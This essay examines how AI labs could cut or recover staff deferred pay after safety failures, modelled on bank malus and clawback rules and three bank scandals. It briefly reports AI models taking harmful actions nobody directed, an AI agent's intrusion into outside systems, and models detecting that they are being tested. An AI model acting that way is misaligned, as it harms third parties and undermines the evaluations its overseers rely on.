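# Defining and Judging the Safety Failures That Should Cost AI Lab Staff Deferred Pay

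## What malus and clawback are, and what a trigger must specify

Malus and clawback are two ways for an employer to take pay from someone after a failure comes to light. Malus cuts or cancels pay that the company has awarded but that has not yet vested, meaning that the employee does not yet own it. Clawback recovers pay that the employee has already received. A simpler option is to cut the current year's bonus before awarding it. The term "pay penalty" covers all three. Banks widely adopted these penalties after the 2008 financial crisis, when it became clear that traders and executives had collected bonuses on business whose losses arrived years later. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar delay, since a decision to skip a test may look harmless and profitable for a long time before anyone learns otherwise.

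Suppose an engineer at an AI lab receives shares worth $400,000 in January 2026, and a quarter of them vest each January from 2027 to 2030. This is deferred pay, which the company awards for one period and hands over later. She also earns a yearly bonus of about $50,000. In June 2028 the company discovers that she skipped a required safety test two years earlier. By then half the shares have vested. Ignoring any change in share price, malus lets the company cancel some or all of the $200,000 in unvested shares, and clawback lets it demand back some or all of the $200,000 that has vested. It can also cut her 2028 bonus, though that bonus is for work unrelated to the test. If the company had made the discovery in June 2030, it would have had no unvested shares to cancel.

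A trigger is an event that allows or requires a pay penalty once someone has established that it happened. Cancelling an award is administratively easy, but deciding whether a skipped test or a break-in by an AI agent should count as a trigger, and who should be penalized for it, is much harder.

### How AI labs pay their staff

AI labs pay salaries in cash and much of the rest of their staff's pay in equity. The equity includes options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of a share once the holder meets certain conditions. Some of the best recent figures concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly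 Stock And Options* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 pay at $17.96 million. His salary was $654,167, less than 4% of the total, while stock and option awards made up about three-quarters. He and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each ended the year with 1,717,000 unvested RSUs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* values each holding at around $30.3 million, but at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, each is worth about $143 million.

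Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, has a real four-year award much like the engineer's. When he joined in 2024, he received 14 million options at $1.30 a share. A quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the following three, so about 8.17 million were still unvested at the end of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the paper's companion article on the same prospectus, values those options at about $134 million at that date. Malus could have taken at most that amount from this award, and each month about 290,000 more options vest, after which malus can no longer cancel them.

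Executive pay is a poor guide to other employees' pay. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to the prospectus figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but the pay tables cover only the top few. Evidence on researchers' pay comes mostly from press reports. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes cash packages in the high six and seven figures at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also reports that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers stock that vests quickly enough to become cash within months, which leaves little unvested pay for malus to reduce.

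What happens to equity when someone leaves depends on whether it has vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that staff must stay six months before any stock vests, and that he lost all of his because he left after four. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If OpenAI found a failure in his work there, malus could not apply to any shares that had vested, so the company would have to use clawback.

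Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs sometimes arrange a sale themselves. Anthropic bought back shares in June 2025, and $1.15 million of each Amodei's reported pay for that year came from the buyback. A stock-market listing makes selling far easier. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most existing holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders cannot sell for up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) also reports that other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. A lock-up delays the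 sale of shares that already belong to the employee, but it is no substitute for deferral because the company cannot cancel those shares unless it reserved that right when it made the award.

Unvested equity is therefore the easiest pay for a lab to withhold, because the company still holds it. To get vested shares back, the company has to pursue a person who may have sold them, paid tax on them or given them away, and it may have to sue. Anthropic's founders, for example, might give theirs away. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each has made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy.

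A lab can apply malus only if the award includes a term for it, and it will struggle to add one to existing awards without the holders' consent. Severance terms can also conflict with malus. Rao's contract gives him additional vesting if Anthropic dismisses him without cause, so a pay penalty would have to take precedence over that promise, or he could leave with the shares. A rival that wants an engineer badly enough can also compensate her for whatever she forfeits.

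Equity also creates a conflict of interest, because the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release often own shares that would probably lose value if they held the model back. A lab could remove that conflict by paying them in cash instead, but then it would have little to withhold unless it deferred some of the cash.

### The documents behind a trigger

A bank can use decades of regulation to define a failure, whereas an AI lab has mostly its own published commitments, beginning with its safety framework. This is the lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework sets thresholds, such as the point where a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes the protections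 that should be in place for a model that crosses one.

The lab runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testers set the model tasks in fields such as hacking or virology, often with its usual refusals switched off, and judge how far it gets. A poor score does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which Coxon told Axios is now an everyday fact of working with models. So a lab can run every evaluation it promised and still be wrong about whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is a different failure from never running the evaluations.

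The lab then publishes a system card (some labs call it a model card) with the model, reporting on its testing, risks and safeguards. The card is a useful dated public record for anyone judging a pay penalty. If the framework promised an evaluation and the card has no result for it, the omission needs explaining. But the lab writes the card itself, and it may have run the evaluation without reporting the result.

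### The six parts of a scheme

A rule such as "Staff responsible for a serious safety failure may lose deferred pay" is easy for a board to adopt, but it leaves almost every decision to whoever has to apply it. A workable scheme must specify six things, which the table fills in for an invented trigger. The answers show the level of detail required, and several are open to dispute.

| Part | What the scheme must settle | A possible answer |
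|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | The lab releases a model without an evaluation that its safety framework requires |
| Evidence | What proves it, and how late proof may arrive | Test logs and the release approval, if they come to light within three years |
| Standard of fault | Whether someone must have done wrong | The person knew, or should have known, that the evaluation was missing |
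| People | Whose pay is at stake | Whoever approved the release, and the executive in charge of evaluations |
| Decider | Who finds the facts and sets the penalty | The remuneration committee, after a report by an outside investigator |
| Amount | How much pay, and from which awards | Between a quarter and all of the unvested shares awarded for the year of release |

The event in the table is a process trigger, which applies when someone fails to follow a required step, whether or not harm follows. An outcome trigger instead applies when something harmful or dangerous happens, such as an unauthorised intrusion by a lab's model. Anthropic warns investors of such outcomes in its prospectus. The first risk factor, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including "harmful actions that no user or third party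 directed".

The choice of event tends to affect the other things a trigger must specify. A lab can usually check its logs to see whether an evaluation took place. After an intrusion, though, the facts may take months to establish, and the cause may be a series of small decisions by people who each acted sensibly. A fault-based trigger, which applies only if the person did wrong or fell below a standard of care, might then apply to nobody. A no-fault trigger would apply simply because the intrusion happened, and would take money from people who could not have prevented it. A drafter who chooses the event before considering fault has therefore probably limited the options for fault without meaning to.

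A safety scheme can leave out important people because of how it defines who is covered. Many pay rules for listed companies cover "executive officers". According to Gerut, only two of Anthropic's seven co-founders, the Amodeis, have that status, although the other five have titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer. A scheme that covered only executive officers would leave out those five, including some of the people closest to how the company trains its models.

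Anthropic's board also shows why the decider should be chosen carefully. The natural choice would be the compensation committee (the American name for a remuneration committee). Its chair is Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Financial Express reports. He is also one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* That would make him well informed about a case, but he might be ruling on a failure that his own safety committee had missed.

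A penalty set as a percentage of the unvested award, unlike a fixed dollar amount, changes in value with the share price, and Anthropic's has risen sharply. On his vesting schedule, Rao would have had 8.17 million of his original options still to vest at the end of 2025 and roughly 5 million when the company listed eleven months later. At $83 a share, those 5 million were worth about $400 million, three times what the 8.17 million had been worth. A penalty of half the unvested award would therefore have tripled over those eleven months for the same conduct.

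### Safety-linked pay at AI labs today

As of December 2026, we had found no frontier lab with a pay penalty for safety failures. NDTV Profit reports two conditions on the equity Anthropic gave its top executives in 2026. One is continued service, and the other is a "performance" condition, which the company meets when the registration statement for its share offering takes effect. The "performance" condition has nothing to do with how safely anyone worked.

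The lack of any known example is weaker evidence than it may seem that no lab has a safety clause in its contracts. Anthropic's prospectus runs to nearly 440 pages, and press accounts of it focus on how much the executives stand to gain and include little on how they might forfeit it. Private labs need not publish their award agreements. In *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to list in 2027, which may make its terms public. Until then, a lab could have a safety clause without outsiders knowing, though a company that wanted credit for caution would have little apparent reason to keep it quiet.

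A lack of legal means is an unlikely explanation. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and an SEC rule already requires listed companies to recover some executive pay after they correct their accounts. Boards also set non-financial conditions. Gerut describes two share awards that Elon Musk received from SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, before it listed in June 2026. Both depend on the company's market value, but one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. A board could similarly make an award depend on completing an evaluation.

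Outside the labs, some companies have begun to factor AI into executive pay. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, reports on a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026, the documents in which US public companies set out executive pay for their shareholders. It found 58 companies, or 2%, that factor AI into executive incentives. Of those 58, only 12%, about seven companies, use an explicit AI metric, while 60% place AI within broader technology or transformation goals and 28% consider it when they assess an executive's individual performance.

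Most of these companies are paying executives to adopt AI. One industrial company bases roughly 5% of its annual incentive on the adoption and use of AI tools, in place of an earlier environmental and social component. The closest example to a safety goal comes from an organisation that includes guidelines for AI use and the management of its risks among one executive's personal goals. Even there, the executive earns more for doing well rather than losing an existing award after a failure. Haggerty does not discuss malus or clawback, so the figure of 58 does not measure how many companies penalise AI safety failures, and the review does not establish whether any of them do.

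## The triggers written into bank pay rules

A lab writing its first safety trigger could draw on those that bank regulators have drafted since the 2008 crisis. The early triggers depended mostly on financial results. Later ones also cover broken rules and failed controls, which are much closer to what a safety scheme needs.

### From losses to misconduct

The Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities, explained in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) why regulators wanted banks to defer bonuses. It compared two employees who earn their bank the same profit in a year. One is a trader who closes every position by the end of the day, so his trades can lose the bank money only during that day. The other makes long-term loans, which bring in large fees at once but can go bad years later. Many banks paid the two about the same despite this difference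 in risk.

Paying staff in shares had not solved the problem. The Forum gave three common explanations: staff concentrated on the targets that would earn them the shares, most thought their own work had almost no effect on the share price, and many people in the industry thought the price itself rewarded short-term results. Ordinary vesting did little to help, because employees lost unvested shares only if they left. Equity at AI labs can have the same weakness. The shares that Anthropic gave its executives in 2026 had two reported conditions, and neither would take any shares away for a bad decision.

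The Forum suggested putting some or all of each bonus into something like an escrow account and reversing it if the bank did badly or the employee's risks went wrong. It called this clawback, though most of it is now called malus. That September its successor, the Financial Stability Board, issued the *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) at the request of the G20 governments. Under these standards, a bank was to take back unvested pay if the bank or the employee's business line made a negative contribution in any year before vesting.

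The Forum had already seen a weakness in these outcome triggers. Some risks rarely materialise but cause enormous losses when they do. An employee who takes such a risk will usually collect her full bonus, especially if she expects to leave soon, so a scheme based only on results would encourage her to take it. The Forum also warned that a clawback might be legally enforceable only if it rested on measures that people could observe and verify. It made an exception for fraud and breaches of risk policy, arguing that these should be grounds for clawback because employers in most countries could already dismiss someone for them.

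The Forum wanted regulators to act because it doubted that banks would change on their own. A bank that held back bonuses while its rivals paid in full could expect to lose staff, and AI labs competing for the same researchers have a similar reason to hesitate. In several surveys, over 80% of market participants thought pay had helped build up the risks behind the crisis. The surveys did not measure how much pay actually contributed, and the Forum called it one factor among many.

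Misconduct then became a larger concern. Traders manipulated interest-rate benchmarks and currency markets, and banks sold customers unsuitable products. The Financial Stability Board's *Supplementary Guidance to the FSB Principles and Standards on Sound Compensation Practices* (2018) cites an estimate of more than $320 billion in fines and restitution at the 50 largest EU and US firms. Such misconduct can look like good performance until someone discovers it, so a trigger that depends on poor results may come too late.

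The Board asked banks to adjust pay in at least two situations. The first is misconduct that causes significant loss to the bank, its customers or its counterparties (the firms it deals with). The second is fraud, gross negligence or a material failure of risk controls, including serious breaches of the bank's own rules, "regardless of the scale of the damage". The second category includes process triggers, so if a lab adopted it, releasing a model without an evaluation that its safety framework required could count even if the model turned out to be harmless. The first category might not cover losses to a company whose systems were broken into by a lab's model, because that company might be neither a customer nor a counterparty of the lab.

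The guidance is not binding. The Board left banks to write their own definitions of misconduct, but asked them to specify their triggers in advance.

### The three UK triggers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has turned these ideas into rules. The current wording is in its *PRA Rulebook* (2025), an instrument in force since 16 October 2025, which shortened the minimum deferral period but left the three triggers unchanged. A companion document, the PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), also known as SS2/17, sets out how the regulator expects banks to apply them.

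The triggers apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks. A bank can exempt anyone who earns £660,000 or less in total if variable pay (bonuses and other performance-related awards) makes up no more than 33% of that.

| Trigger | Malus expected? | Clawback required? | Words that leave room for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee misbehaviour or material error | Yes | Yes | "reasonable evidence", "misbehaviour", "material" |
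| Material downturn in financial performance | Yes | No | "material", "relevant business unit" |
| Material failure of risk management | Yes | Yes | "material", "failure of risk management" |

The bank needs "reasonable evidence" of misbehaviour or error. The rule sets no test for this, but the phrase seems to allow a bank to act on less than proof, and before a court or regulator has reached a finding. The word "material" applies only to the error, so on a literal reading any misbehaviour is enough, while a mistake counts only if it is serious. The rule does not specify how to measure seriousness, which could depend on the loss that followed, the loss that might have followed, or how far the person departed from procedure.

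If an AI lab applied this trigger to the engineer who skipped a required safety test, skipping it to meet a deadline would count as misbehaviour, while forgetting it would count as an error. She and the lab could then disagree about whether the error was material. She could argue that the model turned out to be safe, and the lab could reply that nobody knew that at release. The trigger's wording does not settle this disagreement.

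The rule also refers to "employee misbehaviour" without limiting it to the person whose pay is at stake. The PRA asks banks, in its supervisory statement, to consider colleagues who knew about a failure, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and did not do enough about it. A 2025 rule presses banks to consider managers too, after the PRA found that no senior manager lost pay in 80% of the risk events that led to malus, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulatory reform emphasising individual accountability through remuneration*.

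A material downturn is usually the easiest trigger to prove, since it will show in the bank's accounts and doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong. The bank still has to choose a baseline, because profit might fall by 30% from a record year and remain above budget, or fall by 10% while every rival's rises. The rule calls for only malus here. It gives no reason, but the distinction makes sense because an unvested award is still conditional, whereas clawback would take money from people who had already received it and might have had no part in the downturn.

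This trigger would do little for safety at an AI lab, because a lab can skip a test and still earn record revenue. It could even discourage caution, because staff could lose pay if their lab delayed a model to fix a safety problem and revenue fell as a result.

A material failure of risk management is the most useful of the three triggers for a lab. The bank has to show that its controls failed but not that it lost money, because the PRA expressly includes failures that cost the bank nothing. A loss alone does not prove that risk management failed. Suppose one lending desk exceeds its limit for six months and every borrower repays, while another stays within its limit and loses £20 million when a borrower collapses. The first desk is the better candidate for this trigger, though the second will probably attract more attention.

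The PRA suggests that banks establish a failure of this kind with evidence such as root-cause analyses, audit findings and accountability reviews. To meet this trigger, the bank does not have to show that the person whose pay is at stake was at fault. Before recovering vested pay, however, it must consider how close she was to the failure and how much responsibility she had. These factors affect whether the bank should recover her pay and how much.

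The malus and clawback rules also differ in force. Under the PRA's malus rule, a bank "should" reduce unvested pay when one of the triggers applies. Failing to do so can count as evidence that the bank broke a broader rule, which lets variable pay vest only if the bank can afford it and performance justifies it. Under the clawback rule, the bank "must make all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount. Banks therefore have a firmer duty to pursue clawback, though they have more grounds for malus. But the clawback duty covers only "reasonable" efforts and an "appropriate" amount, so a bank could probably defend a decision not to sue a former trader over a small sum.

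### European and American versions

Another UK rule contains an older pair of triggers, which also cover the lower-paid material risk takers whom banks may exempt from the main three. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Structures* links this rule to Article 94 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive. The rule requires banks to set criteria for malus and clawback that cover both employees who took part in, or were responsible for, conduct that caused the bank significant losses and those who fell short of appropriate standards of "fitness and propriety".

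The loss trigger is narrower than the trigger for failures of risk management, because it requires both a loss to the bank and a link between the employee and the conduct. A near miss would not meet it. The fitness trigger requires no loss, but applying it involves judging whether an employee is suitable for her job, and one skipped test is little to base that judgment on.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) publishes guidelines on pay under the same directive. The 2015 version lists criteria for malus and clawback, some of which go beyond the PRA's three triggers. The PRA still expects UK banks to make every effort to follow that version, except where its own rules differ. The EBA's 2021 revision does not apply in the UK.

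The United States has draft triggers but no final rule. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, requires six federal regulators to jointly write rules or guidelines against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at certain financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The regulators proposed a rule in 2011, and the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) introduces their revised version. The SEC's existing rule on corrected accounts is separate from Section 956.

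The 2016 proposal would have put the unvested pay of senior executives and significant risk-takers at larger institutions at risk in several situations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Act* (2016) gives as examples poor financial performance that resulted from departing from the institution's risk limits, and inappropriate risk-taking, whatever its effect on performance. The grounds for clawing back vested pay were narrower. Aon's *Incentive-based Compensation Arrangements* lists them as fraud, intentional misrepresentation of information used to set the person's pay, and misconduct that caused significant financial or reputational harm.

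The American drafters, like the PRA, were more willing to cancel pay than to recover it. The PRA's downturn trigger applies whatever the cause of the poor results, whereas the American version required the bank to link them to a breach of its risk limits. That requirement would protect staff from losing pay over a recession, but it would also let them dispute that link. Reputational harm could matter at an AI lab too, though a trigger based on it might depend more on press coverage than on how dangerous the conduct was.

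The proposal never became a rule. In May 2024 the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, and three other agencies began to propose the 2016 text again, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve did not join them (FDIC, *Agencies Issue Proposal on Incentive-Based Compensation*). Reed (2025), the FDIC's acting general counsel, told its board in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* that the text had never appeared in the Federal Register because not all six agencies had adopted it, and recommended that the board withdraw its permission to publish. By September 2025 section 956 had moved from the short-term to the long-term rulemaking agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a blog post for pay advisers. A lab could borrow wording from the proposal, but it would find no record of banks applying it under a final rule.

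### How one bank adapted the rule

Scotiabank's *Principles Remuneration Code* describes how the Canadian bank incorporates the UK rules into its own policy. Its Clawback Policy, which also covers malus, allows the bank to reduce variable pay to zero before it vests and to cancel or reduce awards it has already paid. For material risk takers in the UK, the bank adds triggers for a material downturn and a material failure of risk management, both in the PRA's wording. It also adds two triggers that closely follow criteria in the EBA's 2015 guidelines: a significant increase in the capital base of the bank or a business line, and a regulatory sanction to which the person's conduct contributed.

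Copying the PRA's words makes it easier to show that the policy covers what the rule requires, but "material" is no clearer in the bank's list than in the rule. The two additions are more concrete. A sanction means that a regulator has already reached a finding, though that may take years. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, so a large increase in the capital a business line needs can be a sign, before any loss occurs, that the business has become riskier.

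Scotiabank's policy calls all these events clawback triggers, but it uses "clawback" for both malus and the recovery of vested pay. The list therefore does not make clear whether the bank would recover vested pay after a downturn. The PRA requires only malus in that case, but its rules are minimum requirements, so the bank could choose to recover vested pay as well. A lab can avoid this confusion by stating which penalties each trigger permits.

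### Broad categories and recorded decisions

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) declined to give UK banks the clearer limits they asked for. Its *Remuneration Reform* (2025) summarises twenty responses to a consultation on its pay rules. Some respondents asked what counted as a "reasonable" adjustment to a manager's pay, or how to adjust pay when someone's connection to a bad outcome was unclear. The PRA replied that banks' businesses vary too much for further guidance on thresholds, which would "fetter firms' discretion". When one respondent asked whether every bad outcome required an accountability review, the PRA left banks to decide how serious an incident had to be to need one.

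This freedom is deliberate. In its supervisory statement, the PRA tells banks to set specific criteria but treat them as "indicative and non-exhaustive", and lets remuneration committees add more. Contracts and pay policies should also make clear that variable pay is conditional and discretionary. An employee could therefore lose pay for something that was not on the list when she received the award. That is hard to reconcile with the Financial Stability Board's request that banks specify their triggers clearly in advance.

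There are still good reasons not to rely on a formula. The Financial Stability Forum reported that some major banks had tried to adjust pay for risk in the mid-1990s and given up. One common explanation was that the risk measures were poor, and business units criticised their own and each other's. The Forum also worried that staff would try to influence any number that determined their pay. But it also saw problems with relying almost entirely on executives' judgment, because outsiders would find the decisions hard to audit and staff would spend time lobbying for better treatment.

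The PRA deals with this by requiring banks to document their decisions. A bank should let the person under investigation respond, then explain in writing the amount of any penalty and the reasons for it. It should also keep records that show how much each person lost over each incident, which the PRA can ask to see. A reviewer can use these records to check whether a bank has treated similar cases alike, although they do not make "material" any more precise.

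Examples can narrow the discretion further without covering every case. The Financial Stability Board asks banks to describe scenarios that could lead to a pay penalty, including some in which employees could lose all their variable pay despite meeting their financial targets. A lab could use "material failure of risk management" as its general category and give releasing a model without a required evaluation as an example. It would then need judgment mainly for cases the examples did not cover, such as an evaluation that staff ran with the wrong tools.

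A lab that copied the UK wording would also need a substitute for the PRA. Banks have wide discretion, but they know their supervisor can ask how they used it. Without a similar outside check, a lab could decide that a skipped evaluation was not "material" and never have to explain why.

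## How banks applied pay penalties after three large failures

Triggers as broad as the PRA's leave most decisions to the board's judgment. Three banks have published enough about a large failure to show how their boards applied pay penalties: JPMorgan Chase after a trading loss in 2012, Wells Fargo after its staff opened false accounts, and Credit Suisse after a client collapsed in 2021.

### JPMorgan and the "London Whale"

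JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed the bank's spare cash and was meant to keep risk low. As part of a hedging strategy, its London staff traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The staff's positions grew so large that other traders called one employee, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank could not easily get out of the trades and lost more than $6.2 billion on them in the first nine months of 2012, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*.

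The warning signs appeared in January. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces the rising risks and losses month by month. Its investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits by the end of April. After one early breach, the bank adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the measured risk and ended the breach, while the positions kept growing. JPMorgan told investors on 10 May that it had lost about $2 billion since the start of April, according to a later SEC order. In the quarterly report it filed that day, the bank stated that its disclosure controls were effective.

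A task force of managers and a committee of independent directors each investigated. Michael Cavanagh, then co-chief executive of the corporate and investment bank, led the task force, as the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) records. The committee oversaw the task force and also did its own review, with its own lawyers and expert adviser. By July 2012 the managers had concluded that the office's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter were poor, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). Both groups published their final reports on 16 January 2013, and the directors agreed with the substance of the managers' account.

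On the same day, JPMorgan Chase announced that Jamie Dimon, its chairman and chief executive, would earn $11.5 million for 2012, half of the $23 million he had received for 2011 (*Form 8-K*, 2013). His salary stayed at $1.5 million, while his incentive pay fell from $21.5 million to $10 million, all of it in restricted stock units (RSUs). The board reduced his bonus for 2012 but took back nothing it had already awarded him.

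The board also delayed an older award. Dimon held two million options from January 2008 that had met every requirement for vesting, but their terms let the board decide how many would vest and when. The board postponed vesting for up to 18 months to see first how well he repaired the controls. The delay would cost him little if the board then released the options and the share price held up, but it let the board reconsider his pay when it knew more.

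The bank penalized the people closest to the trades more heavily. It replaced the senior managers responsible and took what it called the maximum clawback from "those most immediately involved". The filing doesn't include names or amounts, but in July 2012 the bank had said the clawbacks came to about two years' total pay for each person. As at Scotiabank, "clawback" may also include malus here.

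The finding against Dimon was based more on his position than on his actions. The board held that he bore ultimate responsibility as chief executive but credited him for responding forcefully once he understood the problem. The task force went a little further, concluding that he could have better tested his reliance on what others told him, according to the magazine *CFO*. IBTimes UK's *JPMorgan Slashes Dimon's Pay and Overhauls CIO Risk Management* reports that the managers did not trace the loss to any one act or omission, and that the board saw no fundamental flaw in how the bank paid the office's staff.

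Despite the loss, the bank's net earnings rose 12% to a record $21.3 billion in 2012 and its share price rose 32%. The board cited both in Dimon's favour. A downturn trigger based on the whole bank's results would not have been met.

### Wells Fargo's false accounts

The failure at Wells Fargo cost far less at first but lasted much longer. Thousands of branch workers, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorised. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into its sales practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

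The bank had known for years that staff were breaking the rules, because it had dismissed 5,300 people for it over five years. The Los Angeles Times had also reported on the sales pressure in December 2013. According to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, the directors maintain that they did not learn of the dismissals until the authorities announced the settlement. If that is right, the people who could cut executive pay had not seen the clearest evidence of a widespread problem, which was in the bank's own personnel records.

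Four Wells Fargo directors ran the investigation behind the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The four included the board's chair and vice-chair and the chair of its risk committee, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly. So a director responsible for overseeing risk helped judge a failure of risk oversight, which could also happen at Anthropic.

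On 27 September 2016, nineteen days after the settlement, the board announced that chief executive John Stumpf would forfeit about $41 million in unvested shares and that Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, would forfeit about $19 million. Both forfeitures were malus, and the board imposed them before it had any findings, because it was only then opening its investigation. When the investigation ended on 10 April 2017, the board took a further $28 million from Stumpf and $47 million from Tolstedt (Wells Fargo, 2017).

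The bank called both of the later penalties clawbacks, but only Stumpf's required it to recover money already paid. He had received his $28 million in March 2016. Tolstedt's $47 million was easier to take because it was in stock options she had not yet exercised, which the bank could cancel once it decided it had cause to dismiss her.

Over the two rounds, Stumpf lost about $69 million and Tolstedt about $66 million. Together, these losses made up roughly three-quarters of the more than $180 million the bank reported in total. Much of the rest came from eight other senior executives, who in March 2017 lost their 2016 bonuses and part of their share awards. The board said it was holding the top management group jointly accountable and had not based those cuts on findings from the investigation.

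The board faulted both former executives for their own conduct. The directors concluded that Stumpf was too slow to investigate or challenge the sales practices and did not grasp how serious they were, 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017) reports. They accused Tolstedt of ignoring how widespread the abuse was and obstructing the board's attempts to understand it. Her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). She had declined to be interviewed, so the board decided her penalty, the larger of the two in April, without hearing her account.

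Regulators took longer than the board. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, barred Stumpf from the industry in January 2020 and fined him $17.5 million. It reached a similar settlement with Tolstedt, for $17 million, in 2023, six years after the board's penalties. She also pleaded guilty that year to obstructing a bank examination. Each of them had forfeited pay worth about four times the OCC's fine.

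### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's prime services business lent to hedge funds and traded with them. One client was Archegos, which managed the money of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. Archegos bought swaps from the bank, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own. It had to post margin, a deposit to protect the bank if Archegos could not cover its losses. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay what it owed, which cost the bank about $5.5 billion (Credit Suisse, *Report on Archegos Capital Management*, 2021).

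Archegos had exceeded the bank's own risk limits a year earlier. The bank had set a $20 million limit on its potential exposure to Archegos, a statistical estimate of the most it would lose in a default in all but the least likely cases. By April 2020 the estimate was more than ten times the limit, and by August it was just under $530 million. A separate stress test, with a limit of $250 million, showed an exposure of $828 million in July.

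The prime services business then asked for a gentler test. Risk managers agreed to replace a scenario called "Severe Equity Crash" with one called "Bad Week", but Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 the risk department raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million. An AI lab could do the same by loosening a capability threshold after a model had crossed it. A process trigger tied only to the current limit would stop applying once someone loosened the limit, so the trigger should also cover changes to the limit made during a breach.

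Staff had a partial defence, because in January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both the business and the risk department doubted the new numbers. The directors who investigated accepted that the tools had weaknesses but considered them more than good enough to show an urgent problem. Their case was strong because the stress test also indicated one.

At least one person objected. Around September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the risk team inside prime services lacked reliable staff and was run by a salesperson still learning the job. His supervisor agreed. When the two raised the problem with that team again, they were told the team was making progress. A new committee of senior executives discussed Archegos that September, set no deadline for fixing the breaches and did not discuss the firm again for nearly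 six months. Between 11 and 19 March 2021, days before the default, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in margin it held above the required amount.

Two directors from the group board and two from subsidiary boards led the inquiry with the law firm Paul, Weiss. Over three months, they drew on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents. They published their findings on 29 July 2021, four months after the default.

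The board made its first pay decision without waiting for them. On 6 April, eleven days after the default, it withdrew CHF 40.8 million (Swiss francs) of variable pay that it had proposed for the Executive Board, the bank's top managers. Nargolwala (2021), who chaired the pay committee, told shareholders that CHF 15.7 million of this was for 2020 and CHF 25.1 million was for a plan covering 2021 to 2023. The chairman also gave up a fee of CHF 1.5 million. Withdrawing the awards was not malus, because shareholders had yet to vote on them. The CHF 25.1 million also depended on future performance, so the executives might never have earned all of it.

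Nargolwala put off malus and clawback until the investigation was over. Credit Suisse's *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021), published in July, announced action against 23 people. The bank dismissed nine of them and imposed penalties of about $70 million. That averages about $3 million each if all 23 lost pay, though the amounts probably varied a good deal. Some people lost all their outstanding deferred awards, and the bank recovered "some" pay it had already paid out. It did not give separate totals for malus and clawback.

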